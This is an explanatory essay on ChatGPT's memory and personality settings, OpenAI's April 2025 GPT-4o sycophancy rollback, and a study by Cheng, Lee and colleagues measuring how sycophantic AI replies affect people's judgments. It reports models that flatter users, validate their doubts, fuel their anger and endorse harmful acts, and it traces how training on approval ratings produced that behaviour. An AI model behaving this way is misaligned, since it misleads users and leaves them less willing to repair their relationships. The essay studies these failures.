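ChatGPT can now remember a user's preference without being told it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how the memory feature developed. The first version, in April 2024, saved details only during a conversation and usually needed a clear cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reviews a user's chats and records what seems worth keeping. The 2026 version also updates its notes over time, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

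OpenAI evaluates memory by checking whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows her preferences and keeps up with changes in her life. For example, it should suggest vegetarian meals to a user who has said she is vegetarian. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show adherence to preferences rising from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Vegetarianism is an easy case because the user stated it and presumably means it at every meal. If memory instead records that a user likes praise, an assistant could follow that preference perfectly by flattering her. This would not count as a failure on any of the three checks, although OpenAI may test for it separately.

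Users can also adjust ChatGPT's manner directly. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a setting for warmth, and lowering it should leave replies as long and complete as before. Users can also choose a ready-made personality, such as Friendly, Candid or Cynical. OpenAI says that these change only how ChatGPT communicates. But it also promises that Candid will give "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs", and pointing out a gap in a student's essay changes the content of the feedback. A saved memory can also override a personality's style. If a user chooses Candid but ChatGPT has recorded that she prefers encouragement, it may follow the recorded preference instead.

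A user can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about her, and mark a source behind a reply as relevant or not. However, the summary leaves out some details, and the listed sources may not include everything that shaped a reply. She also has to recognise when a description of her is wrong, which experiments on choice blindness suggest people often fail to do.

When a user gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation to train its models, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This training changes a model that everybody shares, rather than adapting it to the user who gave the rating. OpenAI doesn't use training data to build profiles of individuals, according to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*.

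OpenAI does not mention a reward model fitted to a single user in its accounts of memory, personalities and ratings. It may still have built one, and other companies' assistants may work differently. In its November 2026 release notes, OpenAI says it is still improving how its voice model adapts to each user, but does not explain the method. From what OpenAI has disclosed, ChatGPT is more like the systems in the experiments with profiles and stored memories than like HyRe or LoRe.

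### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

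OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights can have this effect even if the signals stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing reply, and the ratings signal scores the agreeing reply 2 points above the correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the primary signal has only 60%, the agreeing reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real weights.

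The ratings were not the only possible cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the problem. On 10 April, two weeks before the update, ChatGPT had also begun drawing on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. The company said it had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The episode is therefore better evidence about ratings than about memory, though it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

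OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they can include the kind of comparison that personalisation relies on. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' positive response and released it.

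By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from early usage and feedback. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI initially said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not sufficiently considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

### One shared model and many personal ones

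The GPT-4o episode shows that a commercial product can become more sycophantic when its training gives more weight to what users like, and that tests based on users' approval can miss this. It doesn't show that fitting an assistant to one person's choices makes it flatter that person, because GPT-4o was one model trained on pooled feedback, and it also flattered people who had never rated a reply or had rated flattery badly.

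Individual ratings could have the same fault, but the harm would be distributed differently. Suppose 60% of users score agreement one point above correction and the other 40% score it one point below. On average, agreement leads by 0.2 points, and a shared model applies that small margin to everyone. With a separate reward for each user, the 40% would get the corrections they prefer, but the margin favouring agreement would be five times as large for the 60%.

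The problem would also be harder to notice. A very large number of people saw GPT-4o change at once, but if an assistant gradually became more flattering to the student alone, she would have nothing to compare it with. The developer's averages might not change either, because other people's assistants could become more critical at the same time.

OpenAI nevertheless responded partly by promising more personalisation. It argued that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and said users would be able to choose between personalities and influence their conversations through real-time feedback. Users choose a personality knowingly, but real-time feedback is riskier because it could reproduce the problem with thumbs-up ratings for individual users.

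### What people rate highly and what they do next

A reply can please a user and still leave them worse off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both effects by asking people about personal conflicts after an AI had either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

They first measured how often 11 models endorse what users do. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took an explicit position. The typical model took one on 1,432 of the statements. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, appears to mean percentage points, since the gaps on its three datasets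 were 48, 51 and 47.

The experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. About two thirds imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read one AI-written reply, which either endorsed what they had done or said they were in the wrong. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, over eight turns. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

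The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after the endorsing replies than after the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
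| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the endorsing replies higher and were less inclined to apologise or make amends after reading them. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

A system that learned from these ratings would, on average, learn to give endorsing replies. The participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how much they favoured such replies. This suggests that the preference is widely shared, in which case a model can learn it from pooled training without personal weights, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o. People may still differ in ways that these measures don't capture.

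The results are also relevant to personalising tone while keeping judgments the same for everyone. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, so letting users choose the tone may do little harm of this kind. But flattering verdicts still influenced participants when the tone was cool. Participants trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies affected their judgment just as much.

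Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral condition because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore compare endorsement with disapproval, and can't show how either compares with getting no advice. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have behaved well, and a model that called their actions unacceptable would have given them worse advice than one that endorsed them.

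Participants also answered right after a single session, so the results cover what they intended to do, not how the relationships turned out. The students in Jain and colleagues' study used a chatbot for two weeks, but the study measured the chatbot's answers rather than how the students fared. To find out whether people's choices are good for them, researchers would have to return to the same people later. They could ask, for example, whether the student who picked praise had improved her essays and was still glad of the comments.

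### Limits on what an assistant may adapt

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI promises that personalisation in its own consumer products will never override any principle above the "guideline" level, the lowest in the document's ranking. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 edition ranked the rules against lying and sycophancy above guidelines but made the advice to express uncertainty a guideline.

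If the later edition kept those levels, ChatGPT is allowed to leave out expressions of doubt for a user who dislikes them, but not to give her essay praise it doesn't deserve. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because removing "I'm not sure this argument works" from a comment makes the comment more approving. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant when the student wrongly assumes her paragraphs are consistent.

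A written rule is not enough to prevent sycophancy, since the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against it two months before the GPT-4o update. After rolling back the update, OpenAI said that behaviour problems could block a release and that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. A personalised assistant would need such tests with many different users' memories loaded, because those memories may make a model sycophantic even if it passes the tests without them.

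*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), which predates ChatGPT's memory feature, sets out the benefits and risks of personalised language models and proposes a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements. It predicts that personalised models will become feasible with small technical advances, but leaves open how a product as large as ChatGPT could learn from each user's feedback. It also notes that such a framework would be difficult to implement and enforce.

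Cheng and colleagues propose that developers train models for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and that regulators could require sycophancy audits before release. They also suggest warning users about sycophantic tendencies, but their results give some reason to doubt that this would help. Telling people that an AI had written the advice didn't reduce its effect, though a warning specifically about flattery might work better.

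### Who decides where the limits lie

All these proposals require someone to decide when agreement has gone too far. Cheng and colleagues use the verdicts of a Reddit forum as their main standard for personal conflicts, and acknowledge that these may reflect the norms of a particular population. A user from a community where people apologise more or less readily might reasonably reject those verdicts, and a limit on personalisation can then impose other people's values on her.

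OpenAI shares part of this worry. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, the company says it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be adjudicating morality very broadly. Yet after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote of users' ratings that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

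These positions are compatible because an instruction is the user's decision, whereas somebody has to interpret a rating. Even a developer who trains directly on ratings interprets them, by treating approval as the goal. This answers people who want no limits at all, but it doesn't settle who should set the limits.

One possibility is to ask the public, and OpenAI said after the rollback that it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. People who rate flattering replies highly might also vote for flattering defaults, but they might not, because judging a general rule is different from judging a reply about their own lives. Someone who enjoyed hearing that she was right in a quarrel may still want an assistant that would tell her if she were wrong.

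Developers could also apply the limits only to claims that can be checked, such as whether two paragraphs contradict each other. This would leave out most personal conflicts, which have no answer that can be checked. For these, an assistant could describe how the other person might see the situation, which the sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did less often. The user would still decide whether to apologise.
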